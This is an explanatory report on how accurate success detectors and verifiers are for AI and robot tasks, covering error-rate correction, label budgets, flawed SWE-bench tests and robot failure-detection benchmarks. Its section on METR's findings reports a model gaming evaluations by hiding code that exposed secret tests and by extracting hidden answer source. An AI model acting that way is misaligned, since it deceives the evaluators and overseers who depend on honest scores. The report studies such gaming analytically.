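Let *p* be the true success rate. A share *p* of the attempts succeed, and the detector accepts 1 − *b* of those. The remaining 1 − *p* fail, and it accepts a share *a* of those. Adding the two groups gives

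observed = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If we know the error rates, we can solve for the true success rate:

*p* = (observed − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The correction requires a detector that does better than chance, meaning that 1 − *a* − *b* is above zero.

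Suppose the detector accepts 40% of attempts. If both error rates are 0.10, the true success rate is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 37.5%. If the researchers move to a new domain where the detector accepts more failures, and only *a* rises, to 0.30, the same 40% acceptance rate means a true success rate of (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 16.7%. Anyone who used the old error rates would still calculate 37.5%, more than twice the true figure, and could not detect the mistake from the verdicts alone.

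With these new error rates, the raw count overestimates true success rates below 75% and underestimates those above, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Detector errors also shrink the apparent difference between two controllers. If one really succeeds ten percentage points more often than the other, the observed gap is eight points when both error rates are 0.10 and six points when *a* is 0.30.

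### When error rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that the detector's chance of error depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and notes that real checkers can violate it, for example when certain phrases make a false positive more likely. The correction still holds when only the success rate changes, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues show, but not when the kinds of failure change.

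For example, a detector might accept 50% of near misses and 5% of obvious failures. If one failure in nine is a near miss, the overall false positive rate is 10%. If five in nine are near misses, it is 30%. The rate rises only because the agent's mix of failures changes, since the detector still accepts the same share of each kind. This could easily happen as a robot improves, because it will probably leave the peg slightly short of the hole more often instead of dropping it across the room.

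Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large shift of this kind in language models that graded exam answers. Each grader's score was 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures equally often. Gemma 4 31B graded answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On mathematics, it scored 0.64 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5's. On biology, it scored 0.18 and 0.53 respectively. The grader's quality depended on the subject and, within biology, on which model wrote the answers.

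In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Because the grader's error rates differed between the two models, correcting both with one shared set of rates made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points. Using separate rates for each model no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the uncertainty range was too wide to be useful, because dividing by a small 1 − *a* − *b* magnifies every sampling error. Fiedler examined only a few subjects and doesn't claim the pattern is universal.

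Researchers sometimes have to assume that a detector's accuracy on a checked sample also holds for kinds of cases the sample didn't include. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier decided which pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. On a small sample checked by people, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The sample contained no pairs in which both items came from human reviewers, so they had to assume that the same rates applied to those pairs, and they acknowledge that they hadn't tested this.

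### How many labels does each domain need?

If error rates don't carry over, someone has to measure them again in each new domain. The standard formula for the number of labels is

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*²

Here *c* is the expected accuracy on one class of attempt, *m* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385. The builder must measure accuracy on successes and failures separately, which takes about 385 labeled examples of each, or 770 labels for one domain and 15,400 for 20 domains.

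This calculation assumes that the attempts are drawn randomly and independently from each class, that the labels are correct, and that the error rates stay constant within a domain. It also assumes that accuracy is near 90%. A detector closer to guessing would need up to 1,068 labels per class for the same margin. Successes may also be rare. If 5% of attempts succeed, someone would have to label about 7,700 random attempts to collect 385 successes.

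The requirement of 385 answers assumes that the checker's failures are independent, which is easy to overlook. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although the problem's shared difficulty may explain part of this. At that correlation, eight answers to the same problem provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so the requirement rises to about 1,800.

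Estimating only the average accuracy across domains takes far fewer labels. Spreading 385 successes and 385 failures over 20 domains still gives the average on each class to within about three points, provided those 20 are the only domains of interest and count equally. But each domain then has only about 19 examples per class, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The average could be 90% while one domain is at 60%, and a user who works in that domain wouldn't find out from the average. Multiplying the labels needed for one domain by the number of domains also overestimates the total if some domains are known to be alike, since they could share labels.

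With this many labels, people could instead estimate the success rate by judging attempts directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues provide a formula for the uncertainty in a corrected success rate, which we can use to compare the two methods. With 385 labelled attempts of each class, unlimited detector verdicts and both error rates at 0.10, the corrected 37.5% has a margin of about 2.7 points. Having people label 770 random attempts and ignoring the detector gives a margin of about 3.4 points, so the detector helps a little. In the new domain, where *a* is 0.30 and the true success rate is 16.7%, the detector makes the estimate worse, with a margin of 6.4 points after correction compared with 2.6 from human labels alone.

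Lee, Zeng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They tested seven model judges, and none was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat the same number of human labels. A model judge did pass this test on an easier benchmark.

That comparison uses the labels once. The detector is more worthwhile when researchers can measure its error rates and apply them to many later experiments. They can do this as long as the tasks, sensors and typical failures stay much the same, so a narrow domain has a practical advantage even if the detector is no more accurate there.

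### What to hold out

A detector usually does better on its training data than on other data, so validation needs attempts from outside the training set. How different those attempts should be depends on what the builder wants to claim.

Holding out individual attempts, or episodes, tests whether the detector works on new attempts similar to those it was trained on. The split has to keep near-copies together. Du and colleagues, for instance, cut each recording into several clips, and splitting such clips at random would put parts of one recording in both the training and test sets. Chen went further and split his robot-arm recordings by session, so that attempts from one session couldn't appear in both sets.

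Holding out whole tasks tests whether the detector can apply a new instruction. Chen kept two tasks, unclipping a cable and inserting a ring, out of the robot-specific training data. The model of robot arm and the laboratory were still familiar, so a good result on these tasks is only weak evidence that the detector would work with a different robot.

Holding out whole data sources changes the robot, the cameras, the room and the people who labeled the data all at once. This is the relevant test for a detector that its builder recommends for general use, but the result is harder to interpret because a drop in accuracy could come from unfamiliar images or from a different idea of success. RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 95% on held-out sessions, 92.5% on held-out tasks and 78% on unfamiliar laboratories and robots. The 95% figure is the most relevant for a user with the familiar arm.

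Chen's uncertainty intervals for the unfamiliar settings reflect variation between attempts but not between laboratories. Of the 459 attempts in that test, 218 came from a single setting, so the pooled score depends heavily on that setting. Weighting each setting's score equally would avoid this, but it would give a setting with 16 attempts as much influence as one with 218.

A held-out set also becomes a less reliable test each time someone uses it to choose between versions of a detector. Chen acknowledges that he looked at his test sets while developing the released models. He also can't rule out that the underlying vision-language model was originally trained on some of the public videos.

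### Staged failures and the traces they leave

Synthetic failures like those in RoboReward's training data also appear in many test sets. Navasardyan and colleagues distinguish them from planned failures, in which a person makes the robot fail on purpose, and from natural ones. About three quarters of the failures in their benchmark are natural.

Staged failures, whether synthetic or planned, can share features that have nothing to do with failing. If every failure in a dataset is a successful video cut short, the arm will still be reaching for the object in the last frame of each failure, whereas in the successes it will have moved away. A detector can then score well by checking where the arm is. In use, it would accept an attempt in which the robot misses the peg, lets go of the ring and withdraws. Failures made by swapping instructions can have a similar flaw if the new instructions often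 mention an object that isn't in the video. Natural failures tend to be less obvious, as when a gripper looks closed but isn't touching anything.

Randomly splitting the data doesn't expose this problem, because the same trace appears in both the training and test sets. One check is to remove the evidence that should decide the outcome, for example by hiding the final frames and the object. If balanced accuracy stays well above 50%, the detector may be relying on a trace. However, early frames can also contain legitimate clues, such as a robot reaching for the wrong object. A stronger check is to test the detector on natural failures from another source.

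Even natural failures can sometimes be detected without judging whether the task was done. In one of the sources in Navasardyan and colleagues' benchmark, 61 of the 67 failures were attempts that ran out of time, so a detector might do well there just by recognising long recordings. Across the benchmark, detectors averaged about 65% balanced accuracy on sources with staged failures and about 60% on those with natural ones. The tasks and cameras also differed between the two groups, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from staging.

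## Why is success easier to define in a narrow domain?

A detector's error rate is measured against labels, and the people who write the labels need a success criterion. People usually argue that this criterion is easier to write in a narrow domain because there are fewer kinds of acceptable result, fewer requirements go unstated, the evidence always takes the same form, and the builder can write the criterion once and reuse it for many attempts. These reasons all hold for the gears, but each fails for some other narrow tasks.

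### Where the argument holds and where it breaks

Success is easier to define when a short rule separates good results from bad ones, however many good results there are. A gear that belongs on a peg has roughly one acceptable final position, whereas a tidy kitchen can look a thousand different ways, but this difference alone doesn't make success easier to define for the gear. A theorem can have any number of valid proofs, and the Lean kernel checks all of them with the same rules. A single right answer, on the other hand, can be hard to specify. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on whether people can safely delegate work they can't check, John Wentworth (2024) imagines shopping for the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. Ties aside, only one model in the shop is the right answer, and he has no idea how to write a test that would pick it out.

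Most instructions leave many requirements unstated. Someone who asks for coffee also wants it kept off the laptop, but wouldn't think to mention it. In a narrow domain the same omissions keep coming up, so after a week of watching gears, a builder will probably have noticed that a gear can sit tilted on its peg and added a line about it to the definition of success. This works less well when an omission takes a long time to show. Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. One commenter objected that anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable. Wentworth answered that he had often noticed his neck getting sore at a desk, and only then looked at how the chair, desk and screen were positioned. Even in a domain as narrow as desk chairs, sitting in one for a few minutes is an incomplete test.

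Stable evidence lets a builder turn "the gear is on the peg" into something a program can measure, such as the height of the gear's upper edge in a fixed camera's image. Strictly speaking, this makes the criterion easier to apply, not easier to define. Stable evidence can also be nearly useless. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does, and the company gets a single expensive launch. If the launch fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector widget can't tell whether he did his job, even if the criterion for a good widget is simple. If each part independently had a 99% chance of being good, the launch had a 63% chance of failing, and learning that it failed raises the probability that his widget was bad from 1% to only 1.6%.

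The cost argument is simple arithmetic. If a criterion takes *F* hours to write and each check takes *c* hours, then *N* attempts cost

cost per attempt = *F*/*N* + *c*

If 10,000 attempts at making a gear share a criterion that took twenty hours to work out, that work adds 7.2 seconds per attempt, plus the check itself. For an errand that nobody will repeat, all twenty hours go toward a single attempt. But *N* is the number of attempts that share a criterion, and it can be very small even for a narrow task. For example, Wentworth considers outsourcing one component of an app. He could state what he wants in a formal language so that a program could check the contractor's code against it, but he expects that to take at least as much work as writing the code himself.

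### Wei's five properties

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists what makes a task easy to verify, and narrowness isn't on the list. His five properties are:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what the good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
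5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Of Wei's five criteria, only objective truth concerns how success is defined. Speed and scale affect how much effort checking takes, and low noise affects how accurate the detector is. Wei includes all five because he is interested in training, and his "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy lists three similar conditions, which are that the system can start a fresh attempt, that it can make many attempts efficiently, and that an automated process can reward each one. Neither list includes narrowness, though Karpathy expects creative and strategic tasks to lag behind mathematics and code.

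One of Wei's examples has all five properties in a domain that contains a single task. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well, worked on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. A program can check that the small hexagons don't overlap or stick out, and can rank valid arrangements by the side length of the outer hexagon. Wei compares optimizing for one such problem to overfitting, where a system does well on its training examples and nowhere else. This is harmless here because the researchers only want an answer to that problem. The criterion is worth writing carefully even for one task, because the system can make a huge number of attempts at it.

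A task can also become easier to check if someone prepares for it in advance. Marking a competition mathematics problem may require solving it again, but with an answer key it takes only a glance. Test cases likewise make programming exercises easier to check. Wei regards this effect of preparation as one of the most important facts about verification. It probably explains much of the advantage of narrow domains, where a builder can expect to reuse the materials they prepare.

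Preparation doesn't always make answers easy to check. Wei's example is the request to name a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous Dutch players can confirm an answer that is on it, but an unlisted name may be either wrong or a less famous player, so a detector that rejected every unlisted name would produce false negatives. An easy check can also test for something other than what people want. Mochen Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, points out that anyone can find out whether a web address from a language model is real by clicking on it. Someone still has to read the page to find out whether it supports the model's claim.

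### Is checking always easier than doing?

The definition problem might be less serious if checking were always easier than doing, since a detector would then need only a fraction of the skill of the system it judges. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an earlier post by Wentworth, argues that the intuition that checking is easier comes from a biased sample of problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Sudoku is an example, since filling in a grid takes much longer than checking that no row, column or box repeats a number. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. But that only means that checking is easier among problems chosen for being easy to check, which Wentworth calls "a less impressive claim".

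His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, because a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

One commenter on the post compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. The checker can avoid this by asking for a taller pile, since anyone can make one twelve inches tall. Likewise, it can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. A success detector that works this way accepts more false negatives to avoid false positives. That is often a good trade-off for training, as long as the agent produces enough clear successes to learn from.

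Wentworth answers that the trade fails when someone is trying to fool the checker, because they will look for cases that seem clear but aren't. He says reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. This is the stronger point for success detectors, because reward hacking exploits a detector's mistakes even if nobody intends any deception.

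Other commenters would require whoever submits a solution to supply evidence that it is correct. A semiprime is the product of two prime numbers, so it is easy to make one, such as 221, by multiplying 13 by 17. Someone given only the product has to find the factors to confirm that it is a semiprime, which is very hard for numbers hundreds of digits long. With the factors supplied, checking takes one multiplication and two quick tests that they are prime. Similarly, the checker could require a proof with each program and send back any proof that is too hard to follow. Security holes in software fit this pattern only partly. A reported hole is usually easy to confirm, but one commenter notes that fixing reported holes one by one doesn't establish that none are left.

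Restricting the domain can make an otherwise impossible check trivial. No checker can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. But programs with no loops and no routines that call themselves always halt, so a checker for this class only has to scan for those two features.

The restriction worked because someone chose it with checking in mind. A domain can be as narrow as possible and still be hard to check. One example is a domain containing a single program, which goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. Deciding whether this program halts means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. A perfect detector for this domain exists. As a commenter observes of single programs in general, it is either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no", but it is hard to find out which.

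A commenter on Wentworth's later essay offers a different defence, arguing that "verification is easier than generation" was never meant to imply that verification is easy. On this view, hidden flaws in a refrigerator don't matter to the argument unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. That seems right about delegation, where the alternative is to do the work yourself. It helps less with building a success detector, because the builder needs correct verdicts without much effort, however hard the task was.

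### Unclear goals and expensive answers

People call a task "hard to verify" when nobody has settled what success means, but also when the definition is settled and checking takes a lot of work. Another reply to Wentworth illustrates the difference with a counting problem. A logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Counting the ones that make the formula true could take longer than anyone can wait, but the method is easy to describe: try them all and keep a tally. A faster computer wouldn't help with the refrigerator, because nobody has described what it should compute.

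Wei gives everyday examples of tasks whose results take a lot of work or time to check. Each factual statement in an essay is either true or false, but checking them all can take longer than writing the essay. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits the general population.

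More money, better preparation or patience can help when a check is expensive or slow. If the goal is unclear, someone has to decide what it means, and collecting more labels won't settle that. The diet example has a bit of both problems, since it is slow to test and "benefits" could mean a longer life, a lower weight or feeling better. A researcher could narrow the claim to "lowers adults' blood pressure within twelve weeks", which is clearer and much quicker to test. But that is a different claim, and a diet could pass the test while shortening people's lives. Some of the apparent advantage of narrow domains comes from substitutions like this, which make the criterion easier to check by leaving out some of what people cared about.

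### Narrow tasks that are hard to check

Narrowness and checkability can come apart in both directions:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Putting a gear on a peg | Judging haiku |
| **Broad** | Proving any theorem stated in Lean | Doing any office task |

Success at putting a gear on a peg is easy to define because people agree on the criterion, though contact between tightly fitting parts can still mislead a detector. A program can count the syllables in a haiku but can't settle whether the poem is good, a difficulty common to creative work. Narrowing the domain further, to haiku about autumn, doesn't make a poem's quality easier to judge.

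Lean covers most of mathematics, once someone has translated the problems into formal statements. Office tasks have no such common language. OpenAI measures them with a benchmark called GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this approach as resource-intensive. Parts of an office task can be easy to check, such as whether the columns of a budget add up, but that check can't establish whether the budget is a good plan.

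The table can't show how often narrowness and checkability go together, and the research literature is a poor guide because people choose what to study. Wentworth suspects that people select problems that are easy to verify, partly because those are the easiest to outsource. Wei thinks that a benchmark without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly complains that benchmarks favour clean, close-ended tasks because they have to run automatically.

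This kind of selection could make success seem easier to check in narrow domains even if it isn't. Suppose there are 100 narrow domains and 100 broad ones, and success is easy to check in 30 of each. Researchers who want a quick, clean experiment study only those 30 narrow domains, while researchers who want a general-purpose system must work on all 100 broad ones. In the published work, success would then be easy to check in every narrow domain but in only 30% of the broad ones.

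Those numbers are invented, and selection also affects broad domains, as the popularity of mathematics and programming benchmarks suggests. Narrowing a task plausibly still helps on average, because it removes some disagreements about what the instruction meant. Laboratory tasks involving gears and pegs were not chosen at random. A fair test would pick narrow tasks at random, perhaps from a list of everything that office workers do, and then ask pairs of people to write and apply a success criterion for each.

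### When precise tests are wrong

Even a precise criterion in a fairly narrow domain can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed it. Hidden tests then check the model's repair. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and others check that the rest of the software still works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

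In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). At least 16% of the 500 tasks were therefore flawed. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model had trouble with, and flawed tests are one cause of trouble.

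In 49 of the audited tasks, many solutions were acceptable, but the tests passed only code that matched details of one particular solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests imported get_annotation, a function that the human programmer had written but the task description never mentioned. A model that solved the problem but gave its function another name would fail.

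In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description left out. In one, a human programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one, so models often made the requested repair and still failed. The remaining seven flawed tasks had other problems.

Both common flaws cause false negatives, but a model can get past them if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Its pass therefore partly measured memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It has a commercial interest in how its models score, but Epoch AI, which runs the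 benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

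Some of these tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails about 144, so even on the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. The score doesn't show whether it passed them with correct repairs, incomplete ones or lucky guesses about what the tests required.

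The tests had these faults largely because programmers wrote them to confirm one specific change, usually after a long discussion with colleagues. OpenAI notes that this is different from defining what any correct solution must do. The shared format also saved little of the effort of writing criteria, because every task needed its own tests. Still, the tests' precision made their faults easier to find. An engineer can point to the line that imports get_annotation and show that the description never mentions it, but can't audit a criterion like "entertaining" that way.

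### When a pass depends on the rules

Another difficulty is that models can cheat on software tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

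The time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluators score these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. The effect is probably this large because few tasks in the collection are long enough to test such a capable model. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

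The standard rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since someone who hires a programmer doesn't want a program that copies the answer key. But a cheating attempt doesn't show that the model would have failed if it had worked honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting the attempt as a success may overstate its ability, because the model might not have had an honest solution. The right choice depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model did under the rules or what it could have done. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts may depend on how fully the instructions spell out the criterion.

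## Does a detector trained for one robot task beat a general one?

People usually agree on whether a gear is on its peg, so if two detectors disagree, the cause is probably a difference in how they process the evidence. This makes robot tasks good for comparing the accuracy of specialised and general detectors. The specialised detector is often more accurate on recordings like those it was trained on, but it tends to lose that advantage, and is sometimes much less accurate than the general one, when the camera, robot or laboratory changes.

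### Gears from a new camera

In an early controlled comparison on their six gear tasks, Du and colleagues tested the six existing image classifiers against one Flamingo model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on all six tasks together. They repeated the test with a camera at the back of the basket, and again with two pegs and a board added to the scene. Neither kind of detector had trained on recordings like these.

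The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the three gear sizes.

| Test recordings | Inserting: classifiers | Inserting: Flamingo | Removing: classifiers | Removing: Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original camera | 98.5% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| Back camera | 60.7% | 90.2% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Extra objects | 81.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 83.6% |

With the original camera, the classifiers scored 97% to 99% on individual tasks, against 82% to 96% for Flamingo. With the back camera, the classifiers fell to between 51% and 86%, and Flamingo to between 76% and 91%. The largest drop was on inserting the large gear, where the classifier fell from 99.1% to 50.9%, about chance. Extra objects lowered scores less, and the classifiers still beat Flamingo at judging removals.

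The scores for the original camera are probably too high for both detectors, because that test set contained every training recording and only 2,076 new ones. Du and colleagues suspect that Flamingo had trouble with removals because it had five times as much training data for insertions. When they trained on only 100 to 200 recordings per task, Flamingo's score for removing the medium gear rose from 83.4% to 86.7%. That fits their explanation, although its score for the small gear fell by about 12 points.

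The same low-data test shows how much the classifiers relied on having many examples. On small-gear insertion, the classifier dropped from 98% to 69%, while Flamingo dropped from 96% to 78%.

A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily produce a better robot. Du and colleagues trained two controllers to insert the large gear, one on the demonstrations that Flamingo accepted and the other on those that the classifier accepted. The first succeeded in 30% of trials and the second in 33%. With 100 trials each, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

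### New instructions and new videos

In the simulated house, Du and colleagues changed the tasks instead of the camera. The specialised detector and the fine-tuned Flamingo performed about equally on new recordings of familiar tasks (80.6% and 83.4%) and on new agents' attempts at those tasks (85.4% and 85.0%). On unfamiliar tasks, the specialised detector scored 49.9% and Flamingo 59.3%. Human judges would score about 88%.

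One unfamiliar task was to arrange four pointy objects in a square. The training tasks included arcs and triangles but no squares. The specialised detector had learned its representation of words from the training instructions, so it was unlikely to have learned what "square" meant. Flamingo's language layers had learned from a huge amount of other text. Du and colleagues think this explains Flamingo's advantage, but its score of 59.3% is still much closer to guessing than to human performance.

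Flamingo did no better on the Ego4D videos of people doing everyday tasks. After fine-tuning, it scored 99% on its training clips and 62% on clips from new videos.

Du and colleagues tuned Flamingo separately for each domain, so it was not a ready-made general detector. Without tuning, it scored about 50% both in the simulated house and on Ego4D. They showed that a detector copes better with change if it had broad training before its domain-specific training, but in 2023 Flamingo still needed examples from each domain.

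A detector trained for one task may need only a few demonstrations. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, to judge single images of a robot arm sweeping a cloth or stacking cups. Before tuning, it scored 49% and 56% on the two tasks. Five demonstrations raised this to 92% and 94%, and 25 raised it to 95% and 97%. This was a small undergraduate project with 100 test images, and ten demonstrations gave worse results than five, so differences of a few points mean little. The images labeled as failures came from earlier in successful demonstrations, and telling a finished task from an unfinished one is probably easier than spotting a botched one.

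Data from elsewhere was a poor substitute for local data. Luo tuned the same model on 400 demonstrations from Bridge, a collection recorded with a different robot in kitchens and other settings, and it scored 52% on the cloth task. Adding the 25 local demonstrations raised the score to 90%, still lower than with the local ones alone. The model tuned on Bridge scored 70.3% on unfamiliar tasks within Bridge, so it had generalized beyond its training tasks, but not enough to carry over to another laboratory.

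### Thirteen detectors and fourteen sources

Each of these experiments used only one or two detectors. For FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues ran 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two with simulated ones. Six detectors were general vision-language models, two came from models trained for robot work in general, and five had been trained specifically to detect robot failures. One source contains only failures, so a detector's overall score is its average balanced accuracy on the other 13 sources.

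| Detector | Type | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 69% |
| GPT-4o | General | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 65% |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 63% |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 62% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 61% |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 59% |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 54% |
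| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 53% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 51% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 50% |

Every purpose-built detector scored below every general model except the smallest one. Model size may explain part of Gemini and Gemma's lead, but the four-billion-parameter Qwen model also beat purpose-built detectors twice its size.

A fairer comparison is between each purpose-built detector and the general model its builders started from. Navasardyan and colleagues ran all five base models with the same prompts and images, and every purpose-built detector scored lower than its base model. For Guardian and FailSense the difference was 0.3 points or less, which is effectively a tie. For RoboFAC, RoboReward and ViFailback it was 4.0, 5.7 and 8.8 points.

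A faulty test could have produced this result, so Navasardyan and colleagues checked whether they could reproduce Guardian's published scores on two of its developers' own test sets. They measured 74% and 85%, close to the published 77% and 85%, so Guardian worked about as well as reported, but only on its developers' data.

### Do specialists win on their own benchmarks?

The two test sets from Guardian's developers are bdv2fail and ur5fail. On bdv2fail, Guardian scored 85%, the highest of the 13 detectors. Gemini came second with 79%, and Guardian's base model scored 56%. The test has 100 attempts, so Guardian's six-point lead over Gemini could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain its 29-point gain over the base model.

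On ur5fail, Guardian beat its base model by 16 points, but four other detectors did better, led by Gemini at 84%. The developers made the failures in bdv2fail by editing successful recordings, whereas those in ur5fail happened naturally. Some of Guardian's bdv2fail score may therefore come from traces left by the editing. On the 11 sources outside these two test sets, Guardian averages 59.6% and its base model 63.9%, with Guardian scoring lower on seven sources and higher on four. The two models appear tied overall because Guardian's large gains on ur5fail and bdv2fail offset its lower average on the other sources.

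The other specialists don't show even this much home advantage. RoboReward and its base model both scored 71% on data from RoboReward's developers, where Gemini scored 86%. RoboFAC scored 53% on its own developers' data, behind its base model at 68% and Gemma at 95%. The comparison included no data from the developers of ViFailback or FailSense. Training a detector on a domain therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work well there. RoboFAC, for example, answers "failure" to almost everything.

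### Motion is easier to judge than contact

Scores depended as much on the source of the tasks as on the detector. Gemini scored 90% on one source of tabletop tasks and 89% on another where a robot moved items between bins. On a source of assembly tasks, where people steered a robot arm to fit small parts onto a standard test board, it scored 60%. That was the highest score of any detector on those tasks, and the average was 52%.

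When a robot moves an item from one bin to another, the image changes a lot, and most camera angles show the change. A detector has to recognise the item and the bins, a kind of recognition that vision-language models learn from ordinary photographs. But when a plug stops two millimetres short of its socket, the image looks almost the same as a success, and the gripper may hide the part that differs. The detector has to judge whether two surfaces touch from very little visual evidence.

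Navasardyan and colleagues based this explanation on an informal look at errors, mostly Gemma's. The detectors usually caught cases where a robot picked up the wrong object, but they often missed a grasp that slipped or a gripper that had closed on nothing. The inspection covered a small share of the errors, and nobody labelled all the attempts by type of failure. The assembly source is also unusual in other ways, since its parts are small and a model may lack information about how that particular board should look. Contact is a plausible reason for the low scores, but Navasardyan and colleagues haven't isolated its effect.

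Gemma also tended to answer "success" in doubtful cases. In one attempt, a toy had stopped at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's written reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or only at it, but ended with "success" without answering it. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma described the apple as being in the bowl, which was empty. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, as Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before its wrong answers and 1,464 before its right ones. A majority vote of the three best detectors also helped little. It scored 78% overall and 55% on assembly, while the best single detector in that comparison scored 76% overall.

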